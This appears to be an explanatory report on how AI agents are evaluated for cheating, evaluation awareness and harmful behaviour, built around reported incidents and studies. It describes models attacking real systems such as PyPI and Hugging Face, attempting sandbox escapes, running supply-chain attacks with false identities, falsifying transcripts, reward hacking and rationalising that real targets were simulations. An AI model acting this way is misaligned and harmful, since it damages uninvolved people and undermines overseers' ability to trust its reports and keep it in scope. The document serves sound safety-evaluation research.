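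### Reading the transcripts

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. CAISI used an AI tool to search its transcripts and had people confirm each successful case it reported. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace this review. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because they often cheated without mentioning it there.

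AI judges did well in one small trial. Wang and colleagues had two people label 58 successful attacks and compared the labels with two judges' verdicts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the labels every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. The Claude judge alone assessed Claude Mythos Preview's attacks. If it made this mistake at the same rate there, about five of that model's 157 successes should not count. That error is small, but 28 attacks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

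The trial also doesn't show how judges would cope with agents that try to deceive them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although these cases were small and obvious tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, unless it gave the investigators different logs.

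### Reporting cheating separately

Evaluators can also report cheating alongside the score. Wang and colleagues report flags and valid successes separately, and METR gave its result under three scoring rules. A fuller report would include how many times the agent tried to cheat, how many tasks it abandoned, which tasks no model has solved, and any contact between runs. Readers could then apply the rule that fits their question.

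Such figures are comparable only if evaluators agree on what the agent was allowed to do. Searching the web may be cheating in one test and a normal part of the work in another. METR also believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Hamin and Edelman suggest that each benchmark should come with standard rules for which tools and methods an agent may use. Clear rules would also make it harder to explain cheating as a misunderstanding. They would not have changed much in the ExploitGym runs at OpenAI, however, because agents already had instructions to use only the assigned flaw.

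## What the model believes about its situation

An agent's behaviour in a test depends partly on what it believes about its surroundings. Testers had worried for years that a model would recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use. The opposite problem occurred in 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI while writing that the registry was a simulation.

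"Belief" is a loose term when applied to a language model, and researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly. They infer them from its chain of thought, its answers to questions, its internal activity, and what it does when they change the evidence it is given. For Mythos 5, these sources gave conflicting results.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces evaluation awareness to an anecdote from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that somebody might have inserted a piece of text to check whether it was paying attention. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet secretly pursued its own goals, and found the model reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs. Anthropic then reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%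 over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about grading and oversight during training meant only to improve its abilities.

These results come from reading the chain of thought, usually with a second model as the grader. The grader's instructions can be very broad. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" as awareness, along with any comment about a sandbox or simulated environment. By that standard, Mythos 5 showed evaluation awareness while it uploaded its package. It was in a test, as it believed, but it mistakenly thought the registry was part of the test.

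Reading the reasoning also misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Models that produce no reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, although their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model directly. They show it a transcript from a test or from real use and ask up to five questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether somebody needed the output or wanted to assess the model. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

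AUROC summarises the scores as the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On 746 transcripts, the 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The newest Claude in the study was Opus 4.6, so the results do not cover Mythos 5 or its successors.

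Details of the method can matter more than the differences between models. All the judges tended to class transcripts by Claude models as real use more often than those by GPT or Gemini models. A benchmark that takes its examples of real use mainly from Claude would therefore make telling tests from real use look easier. The wording of the question matters too. Opus 4.6 classed 60% of the transcripts from the Cybench hacking exercises as tests when asked one question, and at least 95% of the same transcripts when asked another.

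Asking a model whether it is being tested may also prompt it to consider the possibility. This doesn't change AUROC if the question raises every score by the same amount, but it can if the question affects ambiguous conversations most. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests without being asked. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

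Developers can also look inside their own models, as Anthropic does in its automated audits, where one model probes another for bad behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the latest figures, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal readings linked its recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

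### What recognition does to the score

People usually worry that a model will look safer than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how this could happen in both kinds of test. In a capability evaluation, a model may score low on purpose if a high score could lead to retraining or a cancelled release. In a propensity evaluation, it may act more honestly and cooperatively than it would after release.

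The effect can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are graded or overseen. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the model's guess about the test's purpose partly explains this. If a model takes a warning for an obstacle in a puzzle and thinks the testers want the puzzle solved, it has a reason to ignore the warning.

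Knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough to correct the results. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audits, and recognition shaped its choices in 43% of all the audits. The rate of misbehaviour in the other audits was about 1.8% if none of it occurred in that 43%, and zero if all of it did. The correction is modest either way, but it would be larger if the internal readings missed some cases of recognition.

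METR (2026) raised a similar doubt in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. One way to measure the effect of this awareness is to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and run the test again. According to Li and colleagues, several research groups have changed models' behaviour this way, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

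### Anthropic's revised account of its incidents

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mostly on the setup, which had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulations. It was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal research model, was the only one to stop after recognising a real target.

The evidence that the models held this false belief was what they wrote. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A model's training text ends at an earlier date, so the correct date can look like evidence of a simulation.

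Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) revised this explanation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's words alone. It attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. **Biased reasoning** means reading the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. **Recklessness** means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. According to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the milder explanation had meanwhile reached Congress in a letter that Anthropic later retreated from.

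A model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of what it believes because the model doesn't write down everything that influences it, and what it does write may justify a step it would have taken anyway. To look for signs of this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

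Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and Anthropic had asked them directly whether the output looked real. Anyone who trusted the prompt would have started out sceptical, but enough evidence should overcome that. Suppose the prompt left a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet was real, and that each independent sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten such signs would raise the chance to about 50%, and twenty to 99.9%.

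A model that sees signs that its environment is real can still suppose that a good enough simulation would produce the same signs. Mythos 5 did this when it found several genuine internet domains and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". This is a poor explanation because no evidence can count against a perfect replica. It also requires the testers to have rebuilt much of the internet for a single exercise.

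The model's answers to questions were no more reliable. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided on the upload, it acknowledged in as many as 88% of its answers that they might. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the package went online. It also fell abruptly the first time the harness condensed the older part of the transcript to save space, and rose abruptly to about 40% the second time. The model's answers evidently depended on the text in its context as well as on the facts.

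The model's answers also depended on the audience. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. Across all such exchanges, the model withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

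### Rerunning a transcript with the evidence changed

Resampling lets researchers study a model's choices without relying on its explanations of them. They cut off the transcript of a run just before an important action, change something in it, such as by adding a certificate that shows a website is genuine, and have the model continue from that point many times. A grader model records how often the harmful action follows, and the researchers compare this rate with the rate for the unedited transcript. To follow the model over several actions, they use another model to simulate its tools' responses.

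A rerun keeps everything before the cut, including any harm the model has already done. It can therefore show what makes a model continue an attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would begin one. The edits and invented replies may also look unnatural. Anthropic trusts the differences between edited and unedited versions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects the differences less.

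**Claude Mythos 5.** Anthropic cut the transcript at action 67, where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and reran it with added evidence that the internet was either real or simulated. Evidence of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with either kind of evidence. This lack of a clear change in behavior is the strongest evidence against the July account. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought everything was simulated, it should have done so less often when it had reason to doubt that.

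When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model was therefore reckless in the ordinary sense of the word, because it carried on when it had reason to think that people might be harmed and stopped only when it had no room for doubt.

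**The internal research model** took the question more seriously. It spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) working out whether its internet connection was real, and some of the evidence was misleading, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. Even so, its reading of the evidence was lopsided. It took 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, while a fresh copy of the model took 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

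The moment that encouraged Anthropic in July now looks like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and it always did when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Over a longer run, if each stretch of ten actions independently carried a 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same cause kept it going throughout, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

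In another version, Anthropic showed the model only clear evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the targets it had found, but it always continued the task by starting to look for others that might be simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7's error was about permission. When Anthropic questioned the model during its attack, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It reasoned that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website and the names matched. In the unedited reruns, the model went on to interact with the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed this rate, to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. An explicit note from the operator reduced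 the rate to zero.

The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not. The early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, never described its surroundings as a simulation either. It treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise and never questioned its authority to attack them. Telling both models clearly what they were allowed to attack would probably have helped more than hinting that the target was real.

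AISI has made less progress with its own case, in which an agent tried to deceive a programmer. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes its evidence so far as mixed.

### What the interpretability evidence can bear

Anthropic also looked for doubts its models had not put into words. One of its tools turns a model's internal activity at a given point into a written description. Another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

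Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The second tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences on other topics. Both results are consistent with the model being less sure that it was in a simulation than its writing suggested.

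The evidence is thin, however. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the tool that writes descriptions sometimes makes things up. It would help to know how often that tool reports a real environment in simulated runs. If that also happened 19% of the time, the finding about Mythos 5 would mean little.

Anthropic also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. For some of these, the tool produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But such descriptions also fit the answers themselves, in which the model argued for continuing, so they don't prove that the model disbelieved its own claims.

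Anthropic considers the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. The comparison for the internal research model is more informative. In 210 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target and then carried on with its task. Ten of those answers showed a stable sign of rationalisation, while Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Ten answers are too few to support much. The internal evidence makes it somewhat more likely that the models' stated confidence was not genuine, but it can't show that they knew the truth and concealed it.

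### Where the bias may have come from

Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulated" whenever it is unsure will often be right during training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used the conclusion that it was in a simulation to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. For example, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found no single cause for the bias towards assuming a simulation. Milder forms of the bias appeared in training but did not become more common over time, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

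Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that included some impossible ones, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out this training a mistake. In a later experiment, a half-trained copy of the model averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best. With more of this kind of training, the average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

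Biased reasoning alone does not explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than other models. Opus 4.6 averaged higher than Mythos 5 on the same scale but did far less harm when Anthropic recreated the incidents.

### The replications

To learn how common the behaviour is, Anthropic built new tests in which another model, acting as an automated auditor, simulates the tested model's surroundings. One is a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, which the model can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another test uses ordinary software work that the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

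| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, apparently for each model. If those runs were independent, the margin of error is at most about 8 percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and every other model is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could be. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the company's own chart shows a higher rate of attempts for Sonnet 4.6.

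Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This result supports the company's suspicion that cheating in training can lead to more serious violations later.

The absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a deployed model meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The rates also depend heavily on the situation. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun when Anthropic placed it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead when placed at the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours.

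### When the replica is a simulation too

In every replicated run with severe harm, the model treated part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation. The models were correct in these tests, unlike in the original incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot remove this difficulty, and that a model's inference is less worrying if the test contains signs that it is simulated, such as messages from supposed people that read like a language model's writing.

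The problem becomes clearer if the rate of harm is written as a sum over what the model believes. Let *S* mean that the model thinks its setting is simulated, and *R* that it thinks the setting is real. Then:

P(harm) = P(*S*) × P(harm | *S*) + P(*R*) × P(harm | *R*)

Here P(harm | *S*) is the probability of harm given that the model believes the setting is simulated. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of runs when it believes *S* and never when it believes *R*. If it believes *S* in 95% of runs in a replica, the measured rate of harm is 0.95 × 30%, or 28.5%. If it believes *S* in only 1% of runs in real use, the rate there is 0.3%, so the replica would overstate the rate of harm by a factor of 95.

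The 0.3% estimate assumes that the model can usually tell when its surroundings are real. The internal research model was on the real internet, yet in 75% of the replays it concluded that it was in a simulation. If the invented model made that mistake as often, its rate of harm in a real setting would be 22.5%, or 75 times the estimate. The 75% comes from an unusual situation, a hacking exercise with a broken target and a prompt that said there was no internet connection, so it should not be applied to ordinary use. It does show that the 1% has to be measured rather than assumed.

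Biased reasoning also undermines the assumption that a model does no harm when it believes *R*. Suppose a model leans towards carrying on, then finds reasons to call the setting simulated. It will then write that the setting is real mostly in runs where it was going to stop anyway. Harm will seem to depend on the belief, but changing the belief may not prevent it. The reruns of Mythos 5 looked like this, since the model stated far more doubt about the simulation but acted at the same 45% rate. If both conditional rates are 45%, the sum is 45% whatever the model believes.

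The published figures are not detailed enough to tell these possibilities apart. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 judged the setting to be simulated less often than Mythos 5 did, and was also less likely to do severe harm when it made that judgement, but gives no rates for either. Opus 5's overall rate of 31% could come from believing *S* in 95% of runs and doing harm in a third of those, or from believing *S* in 40% of runs and doing harm in more than three quarters of those. The second case would be much more worrying if something in real use misled the model into believing *S*.

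A model's beliefs about its situation would matter less for testing if it behaved the same way whether it thought the situation was real or a test. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model followed that advice without exception, it would never attack anything that might be real, and testers could not measure its hacking ability. It would be better for the model to act on permission, attacking the targets that the prompt names and leaving everything else alone, however fake it looks. Opus 4.7 came close to this in the reruns where a banner or a note forbade access. Mythos 5 did not do it reliably, since a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

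## What a test result says about behaviour after release

Suppose a model behaved the same way whether or not it thought a situation was real. Its developer would still have to reason from a limited number of test runs to use by millions of people. What the developer needs to know before a release is roughly this:

rate of harm in use = sum over all situations of (share of use in that situation × rate of harm in it)

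A test estimates how often a system causes harm in the situations its designers included, under test conditions. It does not measure how often each of those situations arises in real use, and the estimate leaves out situations that nobody tested.

### Rare failures

In the simplest case, an evaluator tests the model in only one situation and it never fails. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

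According to AISI, the exercise in which agents tried to deceive a programmer had 122 runs. If no model had gone out of scope in any of them, that would have ruled out only rates above about 2.5%. Five of the seven models never went out of scope, but they had 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and nine runs without the behaviour rule out only rates above 28%. Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs. A model with that rate would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without doing so. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

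Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million test runs without a failure. A model that failed at that rate and carried out ten million tasks a day would still fail about ten times a day. More generally, if the public will give a model *N* tasks, *n* test runs without a failure are consistent with an average of up to 3*N*/*n* failures after release. Reducing that limit to one would take 3*N* such runs, three times the number of tasks the model will ever do for the public, and no developer can test on that scale.

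The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which they weren't where agents shared information, and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the evaluator notices only a share *r* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*rn*), so a reviewer who catches half the failures needs twice as many runs for the same bound. The rule further assumes that the model, its tools and its prompts stay as they were in the test, and that the runs resemble real use. The last assumption is usually the weakest.

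Evaluators can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure by breaking it into steps. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches an outside system, and the model attacks in 5% of reruns that start from that point. The overall rate is then about one in 20,000. Evaluators would need 60,000 runs without an attack to rule out that rate directly, but far fewer to estimate the two steps separately. This method works only for a route to harm that the evaluator already knows about.

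### The bare model and the finished product

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the rate at which its models compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with a commercial harness and system prompt. OpenAI calls the commercial product ChatGPT in one passage of its report and the coding tool Codex in another.

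A hundredfold reduction is a strong argument for the safeguards, but it means that a rate measured on the model without safeguards poorly predicts the product's rate. OpenAI reports the ratio but not the two rates. If the model without safeguards compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs, the product would still do so in one run out of 500, and confirming a rate that low would take about 1,500 runs without a compromise.

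The result also doesn't show what the model itself is inclined to do. A system prompt can restrain a model, but it doesn't change the model. Companies that build their own software on it may write a different prompt, and the developer's researchers often use it with hardly any prompt. In the Trajectory Labs test, the agents reportedly had the protections that Google gives outside developers, and they still tried to get into Epoch AI's private records. Developers therefore need to test both the bare model, to learn how much the safeguards have to prevent, and the finished product, to learn what most users will encounter.

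OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds. Some of its safety tests use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and leave out the safeguards that surround the model in a product. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent error rates in ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of users would greatly overstate the harm.

The card's most realistic test is probably a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in this test as GPT-5.6 Sol. But software staff at an AI company are not typical users. Even if a particular kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 tasks, that would rule out only rates above about one in 18,000.

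### A simulated attack that nobody asked for

AISI had another way to measure Astra's tendencies without putting outsiders at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking exercises in which everything around the model was simulated. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project.

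The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which the agent had a difficult target, the internet connection seemed to be on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed. Most scenarios opened with a summary of that earlier work, like the ones a harness writes when a transcript gets too long. This put the agent late in a long task without running the whole task. Claude Opus 5 invented the result of every command the agent gave, so no command reached a real machine. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the cyber classifiers off.

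Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Nothing in the prompts suggested such an attack. In some runs the agent created false identities and used them to argue against security reviews that had correctly found a problem.

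Souly and colleagues examined the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing. The agent asked for permission in 82% of runs. Each time, the harness automatically replied that it should use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the agent treated that as approval. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 runs out of 50 to 4 out of 49. That is a useful reduction, but the agent still broke an explicit rule in about one run out of 12.

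The 29.2% figure is most useful for comparing models under the same conditions and finding out which changes reduce the behaviour. It is not a forecast, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and the result depends on the mix. The ten worst scenarios gave 52%. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues believe this may explain some of the attacks. But many runs ended while the agent was still stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA or looking for an email account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

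OpenAI's tests and AISI's simulation rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct. Astra may stay within bounds more reliably than Sol in most work, but go further when every permitted approach to a hard task has failed. To judge which model is safer, a buyer would have to know which of these situations will come up.

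In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran the same kind of test on eight models and recorded the main reason each model gave for not completing an attack. The last column of the table adds the rates of severe harm from Anthropic's own simulated hacking exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Main stated reason for not doing so | Severe harm (Anthropic's exercise) |
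|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | No figure given |
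| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Not tested |

Two models scored zero, for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would not work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well attack. When a model is weak, a propensity test partly measures its lack of capability. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which is more encouraging, but the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real.

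The researchers also tried asking the models what an attack would do, which took much less work. They took the transcript of the real attack and edited its summary to make clear that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either questioned the model or let it carry on in a simulation. As they added more edits, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it carried on attacking in every run, even with 16 edits. When they added a section forbidding the attack, it still attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. A developer who relied on the answers would have been wrong about how nearly all of the models would behave.

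### Situations nobody thought to test

Anthropic says its audits before release did not find misalignment as serious as its incidents revealed. It had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and could not be solved within its scope, but it has since added one.

The audits had found milder forms of the same faults. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. So Anthropic knew this kind of behaviour occurred, but not how bad it could get. Nobody can reliably predict from a mild fault in a short test how serious it will become over 30 hours of work on a broken task.

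The new test is useful for checking whether later models repeat this failure, but much less useful for anticipating the next one. Hacking exercises can differ in whether the task is solvable, whether the network looks real, whether other agents are present, and how long the run lasts, among other things. Even 20 features with two options each give about a million combinations.

Software testers partly solve this problem by choosing scenarios that together include every pair of settings. Fewer than ten scenarios can do this for 20 features, because each one covers 190 pairs at once. Anthropic's gap involved a pair of features, so this method could have closed it if both had been listed. OpenAI blames its incident on the combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Covering every group of three takes more scenarios, though still a manageable number. The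 harder problem is that nobody had thought to list "the agents find a way to write to one another" as a feature.

Even rare untested situations can matter. Suppose one task in 10,000 falls into a situation that no test covers, and the model does harm in 30% of those tasks. That alone produces 30 harmful cases per million tasks, however well the model does everywhere else. Such situations can also arise in ordinary office work, where dead links and missing files are routine. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive that it could not open, and it tried to get online by attacking the package server.

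A test also becomes less useful once developers know about it, because they may train the model on similar cases and improve its performance on the test but possibly little else. Evaluators can keep some scenarios secret and write new ones for each release, which AISI's automated method makes fairly easy. But the method's scenarios were all based on attacks that had already happened. Help Net Security reports that AISI concluded that how to find failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent and open technical question.

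### When the tasks run out

A capability score is only a lower bound, because elicitation is never complete. The AI Security Institute allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The model failed to complete a network built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so the result is very little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

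Evaluators can also struggle to build tests that are hard enough for the most capable models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

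Twelve successes out of 12 rule out a success rate below about 78%, by the same calculation as for clean runs. But they set no upper limit on how difficult a network the model could break into. The AI Security Institute's time-horizon estimates have the same problem. Its narrower set of hacking tasks goes up to 12 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the upper error bars on their time horizons are very wide.

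Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's narrower tasks had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With that budget, a typical run on Zero Energy would have stopped about a thirtieth of the way through and almost certainly counted as a failure.

As AISI says, the result shows only the model's minimum capabilities, because a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve its performance. But the model might do worse against a real company than it did against Zero Energy, which had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders. One important Windows security feature was also off, and a wrongly configured router let the agents skip a stage of the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned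 against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A test that has become too easy for a model takes effort to replace, and the new one may be small. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The company was concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a set of 20 more recent flaws, each worth five percentage points of the score. Some tests are still hard enough to register improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any challenge of the hardest grade. A developer that runs out of tasks its model can't solve can no longer show that the model is below a danger threshold, and the prudent course is to assume that it has reached the threshold.

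### Borrowing from other sciences

Medicine and the social sciences have standard remedies for weak inference, and evaluators have adopted a few. The easiest is to publish error bars that fit the design of the test. If AISI's 500 planned runs of Astra had been independent, the 29% would have a margin of about 4 percentage points. But five runs of one scenario tend to give similar results. If they always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 9 points. The gap between Astra and Sol is too big for this to matter, but a gap of 6 points could be due to chance.

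AISI offers several tools for this kind of work on its blog. HiBayES models results that come in groups, such as runs within scenarios. Optstop continues a test where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. An evaluator who instead stops as soon as the results look good will overstate the model's safety. A third method checks how reliable an AI grader is while using its verdicts.

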